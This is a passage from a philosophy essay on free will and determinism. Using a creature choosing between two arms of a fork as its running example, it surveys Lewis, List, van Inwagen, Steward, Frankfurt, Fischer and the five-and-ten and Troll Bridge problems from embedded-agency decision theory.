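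There is also the question of what else would have been different. If the laws of nature and the past together fix that the lamp-follower goes left, then for it to go right, something in the past or the laws would have to be different. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument concludes that nobody is able to do otherwise in a deterministic world, since nobody has a choice about either. David Lewis answered it in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) by separating two claims:

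- Some act is within my power, even though my doing it would mean that a law had been broken.
- I am able to break a law.

Lewis accepted the first and rejected the second. Suppose the creature had gone right. On his view, the past would have been the same until shortly before the turn, when some tiny event, such as a few nerve cells firing differently, would have broken one of the actual laws. The turn itself would not have broken a law or caused one to be broken, since the tiny event came first. Throwing a stone faster than light is different, because the act itself would break a law. Lewis thought that only this second kind of ability was incredible, and that the argument against free will works only if being free to act otherwise requires it.

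In his talk, Drescher instead lets the past vary. He imagines a property that a past state of the universe has if and only if the laws lead from that state to his hand being up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the past state had the property, and if he keeps it down, it didn't. He can't change the past, but he says he has a choice about whether the past state had that property. This sounds stranger than Lewis's answer, although neither claims that anyone can change the past or do magic.

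Lewis's distinction is sound, but it shows only that the ability would not be magical, and we still need a reason to think the creature has it. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) defends Lewis against van Inwagen but argues that Lewis's view of laws doesn't let him rule out that we can perform miracles. She thinks he needs an account of ability in terms of what would happen under certain conditions. Lewis was working on an account of ability before he died in 2001. According to *Nihil Obstat*, by Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, his outline was that someone is able to do a thing if there is no obstacle to their doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. A wall across the right arm is clearly an obstacle. A lamp that happens to point left is probably not one, since it stops preventing the right turn as soon as it changes. An unbreakable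 habit of turning left is harder to classify.

### One state, two successors

Habits like that are one reason Christian List is dissatisfied with accounts of this kind. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) considers a person whose obsession makes them psychologically incapable of even trying to do anything else. It may still be true that they would succeed if they tried, but few people would say that they are able to do otherwise. He also argues that if someone doesn't try to do a thing, and can't do it unless they try, it follows that they can't do it. This doesn't imply that they would fail if they tried, so "can" doesn't mean "would succeed if they tried".

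List therefore wants the other action to be possible in a full sense, and he wants this in a deterministic world. His solution is to distinguish the state of an agent from the physical state that underlies it. Return to the creature that sees the lamp point left while the smell of food comes from the right. Call its state *A*: it is hungry, it is at the fork, and it has noticed both signs. Many arrangements of its atoms would put it in that state. Take two of them, *a*₁ and *a*₂, which differ in a few molecules in its brain. The laws of physics then give

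*a*₁ → *B* (the creature goes left)

*a*₂ → *C* (the creature goes right)

Each physical state has exactly one successor, so the physics is deterministic. But the agent-state *A* has two possible successors, *B* and *C*, because a creature in *A* may be in physical state *a*₁ or *a*₂. List calls *B* and *C* "agentially possible" from *A*, although only one of them is physically possible on any occasion. The model requires only that the agent's state cannot differ without some physical difference, and that several physical states can underlie the same agent-state.

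This resembles Sharov's argument, in which the creature's body allows two paths and its memory determines which one it takes. But List's agent-state includes what the creature remembers and wants, and leaves out only physical details that a psychologist would not mention. If his argument works, the creature has more than one option even given its memories and wants, which is a more impressive kind of openness than Sharov's.

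The model shows that an agent-state can have two successors, but not that any particular one does. Perhaps every physical arrangement in which the original lamp-follower is hungry and sees the lamp point left leads to a left turn. Then its state has one successor, and List's argument gives it no alternative. It has an alternative only if at least a few arrangements lead to the wrong arm. These could reduce how often it eats by very little. If one arrangement in a thousand makes the creature turn against the lamp, it eats on 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.8992 of its visits instead of 0.9. But it seems odd that a creature's freedom should depend on that one case in a thousand.

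An obvious objection is that the openness is only ignorance. Someone who knew that the creature was in *a*₁ would know it was going left. Similarly, a coin described only as "in the air" has two possible outcomes because the description leaves out its speed and spin.

List replies that the agent's level is more than a less detailed view of the physical one. Our best theories of human behaviour explain what people do by their beliefs, their aims and the actions open to them, and a complete record of the positions of their atoms would not give us that explanation. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List makes this an argument from indispensability. We believe in other things that science can't do without, so by the same standard we should believe in the options that the human sciences ascribe to people. He accepts that new discoveries could make us give up this view, but they would also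 threaten the usual way of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires.

This is a good reason to take *A* to be a real state and not just a gap in someone's knowledge, but it is a weaker reason to think that the creature could have gone right. The creature was in *A*, but it was also in *a*₁, and nothing leads from *a*₁ to *C*. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) raises this objection. If we hold fixed the laws and all the physical facts about the past, only one future is possible at any level, since the agent's state can't vary without a physical difference. To get a second future, List has to hold fixed only some of the facts. That may be defensible, but Lewis and Drescher openly make the same concession, and List doesn't explain why it should be less of a problem for him.

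Others have criticized the model itself. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that the model is consistent but deny that it shows free will and determinism are compatible. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions he says List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent's level.

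List's argument is probably best read as an account of what we hold fixed when we explain behaviour. A psychologist who says that the creature might have followed the smell holds fixed its hunger and what it noticed, but not the state of its molecules. The statement is true and useful, and it doesn't depend on the psychologist's ignorance. Whether its truth is enough for freedom depends on whether freedom requires that the creature could have gone right from *a*₁.

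### When an agent can predict itself

The agent itself faces a further difficulty, beyond the question of what an observer should say about it. A choice machine must work out what would happen if it went right, even when it will go left. McCarthy thought this was harmless, because a machine that decides by reasoning has not yet computed what it will do, so it can properly consider everything its outputs could achieve. But a machine might know its own program and be able to prove things about it.

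In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant show how a deterministic agent's reasoning about untaken options can go wrong. An agent must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of the game. The program searches for proofs of statements like "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks sensible, since the agent gives up the ten only if it has proved that the five is better.

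Let *S* be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." One can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *S* that the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. It then gets 5 dollars, so the first half of *S* is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because in ordinary logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false.
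4. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent's own system of logic can carry out this reasoning.
5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system of this kind that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S* itself.

If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds a proof of *S* and takes the five. The logic contains no error. In ordinary logic, *S* is true because the agent never takes the ten. But *S* is false as a claim about what *would* have happened if the agent had taken the ten, because it would have got ten dollars. The agent treats the logical statement as if it were a claim about what would have happened, and nothing corrects this mistake because the agent never tries the ten.

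Similarly, a person convinced that they would fail an exam might not sit it, and so never find out that they would have passed. But the agent, unlike the person, gets its false belief from correct reasoning about itself.

One remedy is to change the order of the search so that the agent begins with the best result, 10 dollars, and looks for any action that provably leads to it. The agent can prove from the rules of the game that taking the ten does. If its logic is sound, there can't be a proof that taking the five leads to 10 dollars, because the agent would then take the five and get only 5. So the agent takes the ten. This works well when the agent can prove what its best option leads to, but it can't do this for most real options.

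Vladimir Slepnev and others have studied another remedy, a rule often called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent ever proves that it will not take a certain action, it takes that action at once. As long as its logic is sound, it can then never prove that it won't take an action, since the proof would make its own conclusion false. To get from a proof of *S* to the five, the reasoning above would now also have to show that this rule won't interfere, which the agent's logic can't establish. In effect, the rule keeps the agent from knowing its decision until it has made it, as McCarthy had assumed anyway.

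The agent could also act at random, say one time in a hundred, so that it sometimes takes the ten and sees what happens. This helps with dollar bills, but the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action by accident. A path along a cliff, for example, may be safe for a creature that has decided to walk there but deadly for one that stumbles onto it.

Demski described a harder case in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying where it is. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent loses 10 instead. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. If it crosses anyway, it must also have proved that crossing leads to something better, so its logic is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. Hence if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this conditional,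 so by Löb's theorem, again, it can prove that crossing leads to −10. It therefore stays where it is, even if its logic is consistent and the bridge would have held. The agent's mistake concerns what crossing would reveal about its logic, so simply forbidding it to predict its action doesn't obviously help.

With McCarthy's wire, an outside observer can easily solve the five-and-ten problem by cutting off the agent's output, sending "take the ten" down the wire instead, and seeing ten dollars come back. But an agent that is part of the world may be connected to it by more than one wire. Drescher's talk gives an example with two players who can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $99, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. If we cut only one player's wire, defecting always brings that player $1 more, whatever the other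 does. But if both players run the same program, they make the same decision, so the real alternatives are $99 each and $1 each. To compare those, we would have to cut both wires at once and send the same action down each.

We would then need a rule for which wires to cut when the other player's program is only similar, or when the world contains someone's rough prediction of the agent. McCarthy saw a version of this problem. He noted that what a machine can do depends on how we divide the world into machines, but he expected the usual division into people and things to be right almost always. Drescher said in 2009 that his argument needed a theory of what would be true if an agent acted differently, and that he had only a sketch of one. Demski and Garrabrant still treated this as an open problem ten years later. The proposed remedies handle particular games, but none gives a general account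 of what would happen if an agent did something its program rules out.

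## The view that the alternatives must be physically open

Many philosophers think an agent has no real alternative if the past and the laws of nature leave it only one thing to do, even if it would have acted differently under slightly different conditions. *From Neuroscience to Law* describes this as the view that a choice is free only if the agent could have chosen differently without any change in the past or the laws. On this view, when the lamp points left, the right arm is an option for the lamp-follower only if the lamp-follower could go right without any difference in the lamp or in itself.

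People who hold this view are incompatibilists, who think that freedom and determinism can't both be true. Compatibilists, such as McCarthy and Lewis, think they can. Incompatibilism fits how deliberation feels, because we treat the past as settled and the future as open. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* offers another explanation of that feeling. Causes come before their effects, so our choices can affect the future but not the past, and this would also be true in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists therefore can't rely on the feeling alone to support their view.

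### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of that argument in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. He argued that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either.

To make this exact, let N*p* mean that *p* is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it. Van Inwagen used two rules:

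- Alpha: if *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*.
- Beta: if N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*.

Beta seems valid in ordinary cases. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether its explosion would end life on earth, then nobody has a choice about life on earth ending.

Let *H* be the complete state of the world at some time before there were any agents, *L* be all the laws of nature, and *P* be any truth, such as that the lamp-follower turns left today.

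1. Necessarily, if *H* and *L*, then *P*. (This is determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if *H*, then if *L* then *P*. (This rearranges step 1.)
3. N(if *H*, then if *L* then *P*). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. N*H*. (Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if *L* then *P*). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N*L*. (Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. N*P*. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

So the lamp-follower has no choice about turning left, and in a deterministic world nobody has a choice about anything.

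Compatibilists first attacked Beta. If "able to turn right" just means "would turn right if it tried", the premises are true and the conclusion is false, because trying would change the turn but not the past or the laws. Incompatibilists replied that Beta was more plausible than any such account of ability. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample that doesn't depend on any account of ability. Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about "*p* and *q*". Suppose you could have tossed a fair coin but didn't. The coin did not land heads, and you had no choice about that, since you can't make a fair coin land heads. It also did not land tails, and you had no choice about that either. But you did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because you could have tossed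 it.

Van Inwagen accepted that Beta is invalid and changed the meaning of N. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth might have been false. "The coin did not land heads" was never untouchable, because if you had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, shows that the revised argument is valid, given standard principles for reasoning about what would have happened. Suppose that *p* logically implies *q*, and that *p* would still be true whichever of the things they are able to do anyone did. Then so would *q*. The conclusion follows when *p* is "*H* and *L*" and *q* is "the creature turns left".

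Compatibilists therefore now have to reject the premise that the past and the laws are untouchable. Lewis rejects it in his reply, because he accepts that the creature was able to do something such that *L* would have been false. The repair secures the rule but makes the premise easier to deny than it was in its old form. Hausmann leaves the truth of the premises open in that paper and admits that the new definition is artificial. By its standard, a barber who shaves himself is "able to falsify" the statement that 2 + 2 = 5, simply because the statement is false when he shaves.

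Van Inwagen thinks that Lewis's reply fails, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*. *Local-Miracle Compatibilism* (2021) also criticises the reply, but grants that it may answer some versions of the consequence argument. The argument shows that compatibilists must say a creature can do things that it would have done only if the past or the laws had been different, though not everyone has to accept the argument's premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this claim is no more incredible than the fact that everything we manage to do depends partly on things outside our control. Someone who still finds it incredible has a good reason to want physically open alternatives.

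### Animals that settle things

Van Inwagen's argument is usually about people, but the philosopher Helen Steward thinks determinism would also rule out the actions of many animals. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she borrows a distinction between one-way and two-way powers from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because in the right conditions it can't do anything else. Raising an arm is a two-way power, because a person can either raise it or refrain. Steward counts only things with two-way powers as agents.

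Steward argues that many animals have such powers even though instinct gives them their goals. One of her examples is *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. Two researchers in an Australian rainforest watched a *Portia* try and fail to lure another spider out of the middle of its web. The *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, reappeared on a rock above the web, lowered herself on a thread and swung in to catch her prey. Steward thinks the spider settled on the means herself, even though instinct may have set the goal.

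Antony Eagle's review of Steward's book, *AJP Book Note*, gives her argument in four lines:

1. In a deterministic universe, nothing about the future is open.
2. Animals that move themselves can exist only if some of the future is open.
3. Such animals do exist.
4. So determinism is false.

The argument depends mostly on its second line. Steward holds that to act is to settle something, and that nobody can settle what is already settled. If the state of the universe before the spider hatched already settled that she would swing in at that moment, she had nothing left to settle.

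Eagle objects that this puts too much into our concept of an agent. Before Darwin, people called animals well adapted and took this to imply a designer. When they learned there was no designer, they didn't conclude that animals were badly adapted. Similarly, if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in an animal, we would still call animals agents. The objection is strong because people easily recognise agents without knowing any fundamental physics.

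Steward could answer that physicists have discovered nothing of the kind. In an interview (Steward and Law 2023, in *Free Will*), she accepts that the laws of physics apply to her but doubts that they dictate what she does rather than just limit it. She says that people who infer determinism from the planets are generalising from an unusually orderly case. She adds that if someone lets go of a hundred-dollar bill in St Mark's Square, nobody can predict where it will land. She is right that the orbits of planets don't establish determinism for animals, but the banknote doesn't count against determinism either, because a deterministic gust could carry it somewhere that nobody can predict.

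In *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2014), Steward requires only that nothing necessitated the individual action, so that it might not have occurred. She accepts that an agent with good reasons for one action may be unable to choose another while those reasons stay the same. The lamp-follower could therefore meet her requirement even if it couldn't have gone right while it was hungry and the lamp pointed left. It would only need to be true that this particular turn might not have happened, perhaps because the creature could have paused first, even if it was bound to turn left sooner or later. Her requirement fits informed choice well, since the creature can settle when and how it turns even if the lamp determines which arm it takes, but meeting it doesn't make the right arm an option.

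### Slack in the physics

Steward admits that random events among particles would not by themselves make an animal an agent. If its particles settle everything it does, nothing is left for the animal to settle, whether or not the particles follow deterministic laws. In his book *Free Agents* (2023) and an earlier paper with Henry Potter, the geneticist and neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell has tried to explain how the whole animal could settle what it does.

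*Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) lists eight conditions for an organism itself to cause its actions. The organism must keep itself physically distinct from its surroundings, persist, be active from within, and work as an integrated whole. Physics must be indeterministic at its lowest level, and different low-level arrangements must be able to realise the same higher-level pattern. The organism's history must have shaped it, and things must be good or bad for it. These conditions come in degrees, and together they are supposed to give an organism the power to act for its own reasons. Free will would require more, such as an ability to reason about those reasons.

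The indeterminacy comes from quantum mechanics, whose equations give only the probabilities of what someone will observe. Potter and Mitchell infer that the laws of physics and a complete description of a system at the lowest level don't determine what the system does next, which they call "causal slack". This slack is not enough for agency, because in most physical systems chance alone determines what happens within it. In organisms, natural selection and learning have produced structures that let the organism's own needs influence what happens.

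Nerve cells show how this could work. A neuron typically fires if it receives enough signals in a short time, and the exact arrangement of the signals often makes no difference. Suppose a neuron starts a left turn when it receives at least ten signals. If it receives fourteen, the creature turns left, and would still have turned left if the signals had arrived in a different order. If the neuron had received only six, the creature would not have turned. So Potter and Mitchell say that the higher-level pattern causes the turn, not its microscopic details. To explain why the neuron responds to that pattern, we have to look at the history of the organism and its ancestors. A bacterium swims towards a food chemical because doing so helped its ancestors survive, and in that sense the chemical means something good to it.

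This is a plausible account of how meanings can be causes, but most of it would also be true in a deterministic world. A neuron with a threshold of ten would ignore the order of fourteen signals there too. Chance matters directly only when the total is close to ten, and then a stray signal decides the turn. Potter and Mitchell's argument is stronger when applied to longer periods. If small random events add up, the state of the world in 1900 did not settle that the creature would turn left today. That was settled only when it saw the lamp and its nervous system responded. This would answer part of the worry about the remote past, but it assumes that quantum mechanics is truly random, and some physicists prefer deterministic interpretations.

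### Chance first, then selection

Two-stage models of choice give chance a more definite role, which is to help produce the options that the agent then selects among for reasons. Raymond Noble and Denis Noble defend a version of this in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (*Organisms*, 2025), where they compare choice to the way the immune system finds an antibody. When an unknown invader arrives, a small part of the DNA that codes for antibodies mutates enormously faster, producing many new antibody shapes, one of which may fit. The Nobles speculate that an animal with a new problem uses random activity in its nerves to produce possible responses, compares them with the problem, and settles for one that fits well enough.

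The fork shows why the second stage must be able to reject an option. Suppose that on one visit in five only one arm, picked at random, occurs to the creature, and it goes there. On those visits it does no better than tossing a coin. On the others it thinks of both arms and follows the lamp, so it eats 82 times in a hundred overall. If it can instead reject an arm that the lamp points away from, and wait until the other arm occurs to it, it eats 90 times in a hundred. But then it always goes where the lamp points, and chance affects only how long it takes.

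The model works better with more arms. Suppose there are ten, each with a different number of seeds at its end, from one to ten. The creature can smell how big a pile is, but it has time to sniff only three arms, and chance determines which three. If it takes the best of those, it gets 8.25 seeds on average, compared with 5.5 if it chose blindly. It could end up in any arm except the two worst. Its choice is open because, with the same past, it could have sniffed different arms, and informed because it takes the arm that smelled best of the three.

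This is an improvement on tossing a coin to choose an arm, but all the openness comes before the selection. Once the creature has sniffed its three arms, its preference for seeds determines which one it takes. It would also get 8.25 seeds with a deterministic random-number generator, like the ones in the chess programs that Taylor and Dennett discuss. True randomness makes other outcomes physically possible but does not make the choice better informed.

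The Nobles value that possibility for its own sake. They say that if the same events happened again, the agent might choose differently, so it can truly say that its action was not predetermined. They also argue that adding random numbers to a computer program would not make it an agent, because people would have put the randomness there, whereas organisms use chance at every level from molecules to societies. That people added the randomness is a weak reason, since animals did not choose to have noisy nerve cells either.

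### Flies with nothing to look at

If animals do generate some of their behaviour from within, they should vary what they do even when nothing around them changes. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tested this with fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small hook and hung it in the middle of a drum, where it could beat its wings without going anywhere. A sensor measured how hard it tried to turn left or right. The flies were in three groups of thirteen, and each fly flew for thirty minutes. One group saw a plain white wall that didn't respond to their movements. The second group could rotate a drum with a single black stripe by trying to turn, and the third could do the same with an evenly patterned drum.

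The flies made sudden turns in all three conditions, including the blank one. To find out whether these turns were just noise, the researchers analysed the times between them. If turns came at random at a constant rate, like clicks from a Geiger counter, very long gaps would be rarer than they were in the flies. A process whose rate itself varied at random could produce such gaps, but then shuffling their order should make little difference. For the flies it did make a difference, so earlier turns seemed to influence later ones. The researchers also tried to forecast the strength of each fly's turning from its earlier turning. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, did better than linear ones. A simulated fly showed the same nonlinear pattern only when its parts were in an unstable state, where small differences grow.

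So the variation was probably not just noise added to a machine that responds to stimuli. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* later analyzed the data with different methods and also found little randomness. This is good evidence that flies start some of their turns themselves, which is one of Potter and Mitchell's conditions.

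The behaviour is not evidence that the turns were physically open. Maye and colleagues call it "indeterministic", but they mean that nobody could predict it exactly, and they say the processes behind it may well be deterministic. Even a very simple deterministic rule can produce unpredictable turns. Suppose a creature stores a number between 0 and 1, and on each visit goes left if the number is below ½ and right otherwise. After each visit it doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. An observer who knows the number to within a millionth can predict the first few turns very well. But the uncertainty doubles every time, and after twenty visits it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the observer can no longer predict the turns, although the first number fixed them all.

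Flies also vary in their choices at a real fork. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, put fruit flies in a T-shaped maze with a bright arm and a dark arm. About 70 per cent walked into the bright arm. This could mean that seven flies in ten always prefer light, or that every fly goes to the light seven times in ten. In a second test, all the flies from the bright arm would return to it in the first case, but only 70 per cent would in the second. The researchers retested the flies from both arms and concluded that flies have individual preferences and also behave spontaneously. The spontaneity could again come from a deterministic process inside the fly.

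Tom Froese and two colleagues, Karelin and Ikegami, think that unpredictability might nevertheless be a sign that meaning affects what an organism does. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, they start from the claim that if an organism's goals affect its behaviour, then behaviour with a goal must differ measurably from behaviour without one. They add that bodily processes which already have a complete physical explanation can't account for the difference. A fully deterministic organism could never meet this standard, because its physics would explain everything. So they predict that activity in the body becomes less predictable when meaning has more influence on it. Another version of the chapter, *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, describes this as speculation that experiments could test.

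The prediction seems odd, since the lamp makes the lamp-follower's turns more predictable to anyone who can see the lamp. Froese and colleagues could reply that the turns may become more regular while the activity in the lamp-follower's nerves becomes less regular. But even if experiments confirmed this, the extra disorder could have many ordinary causes, such as greater effort or attention. Their standard also rules out compatibilism. Shuffling the lamp's readings leaves the lamp-follower with forty fewer meals per hundred visits, and this measurable effect of information would remain even if its body worked deterministically.

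### Would an open choice be the agent's own?

Suppose that some choices are physically open. The lamp points left, the smell of food comes from the right, and the creature's state gives it a 60 per cent chance of going left and a 40 per cent chance of going right. Two such creatures could be alike in every particle and have exactly the same past, yet one could go left and the other right. Nothing about either creature before the turn explains the difference, so it seems to be luck.

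Van Inwagen called this kind of objection the *Mind* argument, after the philosophy journal that often published it. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (Peped, 2012) quotes him as saying that the argument's proponents hold that an act which happens by chance can't be under the agent's control. Some of them conclude that freedom requires determinism.

The philosopher Robert Kane replies that reasons can cause a choice without making it certain. The creature that goes left is following the lamp and the one that goes right is following the smell, so each acts for a reason, and an undetermined choice need not be like a twitch. But this doesn't explain why the first creature followed the lamp *instead of* the smell, since the other one had the same reasons. Kane also wants people to be the ultimate sources of some of their choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that probabilistic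 causes aren't enough for that. The creature's reasons have causes too, which go back to things it never controlled.

Other philosophers say that the agent itself, and no event inside it, causes the choice. When Joe throws a rock at a window, his choice to throw it has no cause except Joe. Many philosophers doubt that this makes sense, because Joe existed long before he made the choice, and it seems that something about him must have changed for the choice to happen when it did. Van Inwagen and Alfred Mele argue that even if such causation is possible, it would not give the agent control over an undetermined event. In the example of the two creatures, each would cause its own turn, but this wouldn't explain why they caused different turns. *The libertarian predicament* argues that philosophers who add agent causation to actions that would have been intentional without it can't show why indeterminism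 is needed. Steward avoids this problem by making openness part of all action. She would presumably also reject the demand for some earlier fact that explains the difference, because the agent settles the matter only when it acts. That is a fair answer to someone who just assumes that everything must have a sufficient cause, but it doesn't explain how an agent's settling a matter differs from chance settling it inside the agent.

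Two-stage models do better because they put chance before the selection. The creature at the ten-armed fork doesn't control which three arms it sniffs, but it chooses the best of them because it wants seeds, and that choice is its own doing. If it had happened to sniff different arms, it would have chosen among those for the same reason. The drawback is that its control lies entirely in the selection stage, which could just as well be deterministic.

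These replies make it believable that an agent could act for its own reasons in a world with some chance, but none of them shows that chance gives it more control than a deterministic agent with the same reasons would have. Van Inwagen, who still thinks that freedom requires open alternatives, seems to accept much of this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls free will a mystery in his later essays and argues that we are rarely able to do anything other than what we do. If so, most of the options people believe they have turned down were never open to them.

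## The view that freedom needs no alternatives

Some philosophers think that whether an action is free depends on how it came about. An option that played no part in bringing it about is irrelevant, so most of the options we don't take could have been closed all along without making us less free. John Locke gives an early example in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes beside a person he has longed to see, and gladly stays to talk. He never tries the door, so he doesn't find out that he couldn't have left.

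Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go. The man stays for the company and would have stayed even if the door had been unlocked, so the lock doesn't explain why he stays. It might still matter to him for other reasons, as political thinkers who value options in themselves would insist.

Similarly, suppose someone has walled up the right arm of the fork just round a bend, where the lamp-follower can't see the wall. The lamp points left and the creature goes left, guided by the lamp just as it would be if both arms were open. Yet if an informed choice has to be a selection among options, the creature isn't making one, because the right arm is no longer an option.

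Locke's example leaves some alternatives in place, because the man could have got up and tried the handle, and the creature could have turned right and hit the wall. Removing these too would require something ready to interfere with the decision itself.

### Black and Jones

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a case to challenge the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. The principle is about people, since nobody blames a creature for which way it turns at a fork, but Frankfurt's reasoning about why someone acted applies more widely.

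Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible for the action. If the threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts on his earlier decision instead, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. Jones would have given in to the threat in both cases, but he acted because of it only in the first.

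A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide on anything else, Black would use whatever method the reader thinks would leave Jones no alternative, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

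Suppose Jones steals a car. He could not have avoided it, but it would be odd to blame him less because Black was waiting nearby. Without Black, Jones would have stolen the same car for the same reasons. Frankfurt argues that a fact that does not help explain the theft should not affect how we judge the thief. If Jones is responsible and could not have done otherwise, the principle is false.

Frankfurt then looks for a replacement. Under one candidate, people are excused if they acted *because* they could not have done otherwise. He rejects it because he thinks that when we accept people's excuse that they had to do something, we take them to mean that this was their only reason, and that they didn't act because they really wanted to. He prefers to excuse people who acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Someone who stole because he really wanted the car would then have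 no excuse, even if determinism were true.

The story of Black gives little support to that last step. Black makes the theft unavoidable without contributing to it, whereas deterministic causes both make an act unavoidable and contribute to it. So someone can agree with Frankfurt about alternatives and still think that determinism rules out responsibility, as the philosopher John Martin Fischer explains in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Frankfurt's case weakens the consequence argument as a threat to responsibility, but determinism might threaten responsibility for some other reason.

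### Guidance control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that what they call guidance control, rather than access to alternatives, separates the Jones who steals on his own from a Jones whom Black has hypnotised. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, contrasts it with regulative control, which includes access to alternatives. His usual illustration is a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the instructor would have made the car go right if she had done anything else. Fischer (1999) writes in *The Value of Moral Responsibility* that an agent can control its behaviour "without having control over it".

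The learner has guidance control if her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for moderate responsiveness concern what this mechanism would do in other situations:

- It must be regularly receptive, which means that it would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern across a range of situations.
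- It must be weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible situation with sufficient reason to act differently, it would lead the agent to act differently for that reason.

According to Fischer's *The Free Will Revolution*, people make a mechanism their own by acquiring certain beliefs about themselves, including beliefs about their effects on the world. The creature at the fork presumably has no such beliefs, so it does not own its mechanism, though it might still meet the conditions on responsiveness.

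A version of Black's scheme at the fork shows what these conditions add. Suppose someone has put a device in the lamp-follower's nerves so that the creature always goes left. The device does nothing when the lamp is about to send the creature left, but switches the command when the lamp is about to send it right. In a hundred visits, the creature eats about 45 times on the fifty when the lamp points left and 5 times on the others, so it does no better than the left-turner. An observer who compares the lamp with the turns will find no information passing from one to the other.

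But on half of those visits the device is idle, and the lamp guides the turn as usual. Guidance control explains why these turns differ from the left-turner's. If we leave out the device and hold the creature's own mechanism fixed, the creature would go right if the lamp pointed right, whereas the left-turner would not. A creature that goes against the lamp had as many bits as the lamp-follower, but it also fails the test, at least if a lamp pointing left is a reason to go left.

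So a choice can be informed even when the agent has no alternative. Other possibilities still matter to the theory, because responsiveness is defined by what the mechanism would do if the signs were different, but they are not options the creature has when it chooses. Its mechanism must be one that turns right when the lamp points right, but the creature doesn't need to be able to go right while the lamp points left. A fully deterministic creature can meet this condition. Taylor and Dennett also considered slightly different situations, but they used them to explain what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise, while Fischer uses them to describe the process that actually produced the choice.

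This depends on what counts as part of the mechanism. If the creature had hatched with the device in its nerves, one might include the device, and the mechanism as a whole would then not respond to the lamp at all. But nothing would have changed on the visits when the device is idle, so it seems better to exclude the device, though the theory needs a principled reason for doing so.

A mechanism can also respond to signs in general but not to the one at hand. Suppose the lamp-follower can't see blue light, and goes left whenever the lamp burns blue. Its mechanism still responds to the lamp on most other visits, so it may pass the test even on a visit when the lamp is blue and no sign reaches it. Critics of Fischer and Ravizza have made a similar objection about people who act against reasons they could not have recognised. An informed choice therefore needs both a mechanism that usually responds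 to signs and a sign that reaches the agent on that occasion.

### Flickers of freedom

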